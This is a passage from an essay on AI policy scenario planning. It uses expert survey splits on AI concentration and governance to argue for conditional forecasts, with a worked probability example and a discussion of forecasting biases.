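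The experts were split over who will build advanced AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, 46 per cent expected the ability to build it to stay with a few actors and 54 per cent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups, with few in between. An average of these views would describe a moderately concentrated world that hardly anyone expects. This split is a reason for scenario planners to keep writing two contrasting futures and to leave out the middle one.

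The published takeaways don't show how answers to the two questions overlap. If just over 80 per cent expect fragmentation and 54 per cent expect AI to spread, the share who expect both could be anywhere from about 34 to 54 per cent. A planner who builds scenarios by combining governance with concentration needs to know how many people expect each combination.

Conditional forecasts would help. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the split probably reflects a disagreement about technology. One camp expects that better AI will continue to require more data and computing power, which keeps it expensive, and the other expects breakthroughs that make it cheap. Imagine two experts who agree that AI has a 20 per cent chance of spreading widely if it stays expensive and an 80 per cent chance if it becomes cheap. The first is 90 per cent sure that it will stay expensive, and the second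 thinks that only 20 per cent likely. Their overall forecasts are then:

- first expert: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26 per cent
- second expert: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68 per cent

Only one disagreement separates the experts' sharply different forecasts: how much it will cost to build advanced AI. A ministry can write a scenario for each cost level, track the actual cost, and adjust its preparations as evidence comes in. This lets a team keep its contrasting scenarios, and it is similar to the RAND review of AGI forecasts' recommendation to use conditional questions.

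Policy questions are harder. More than 70 per cent of the experts considered a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change in governance, which leaves open how likely an accident is to produce binding rules. A forecaster could ask for the chance of an agreement with and without an accident, but a large difference wouldn't prove that accidents cause agreements. Accidents may be more common when companies release powerful systems quickly, and that speed might itself frighten governments into negotiating. Nobody can check the forecast for the condition that doesn't occur, either.

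The conditions in a conditional forecast can be vivid too, so these forecasts don't escape Tetlock's problem. A sensible precaution is to ask people for probabilities before and after they read the stories, and have them explain any change. The probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, and the options should include "something else", because a handful of scenarios never covers everything. The fault-tree results suggest that people will give "something else" much too low a probability. Students whose fault tree left out the battery, fuel system and engine gave "all other problems" 23 per cent when the right figure was 61, and they knew the parts of a car better than people know the possible outcomes of AI.
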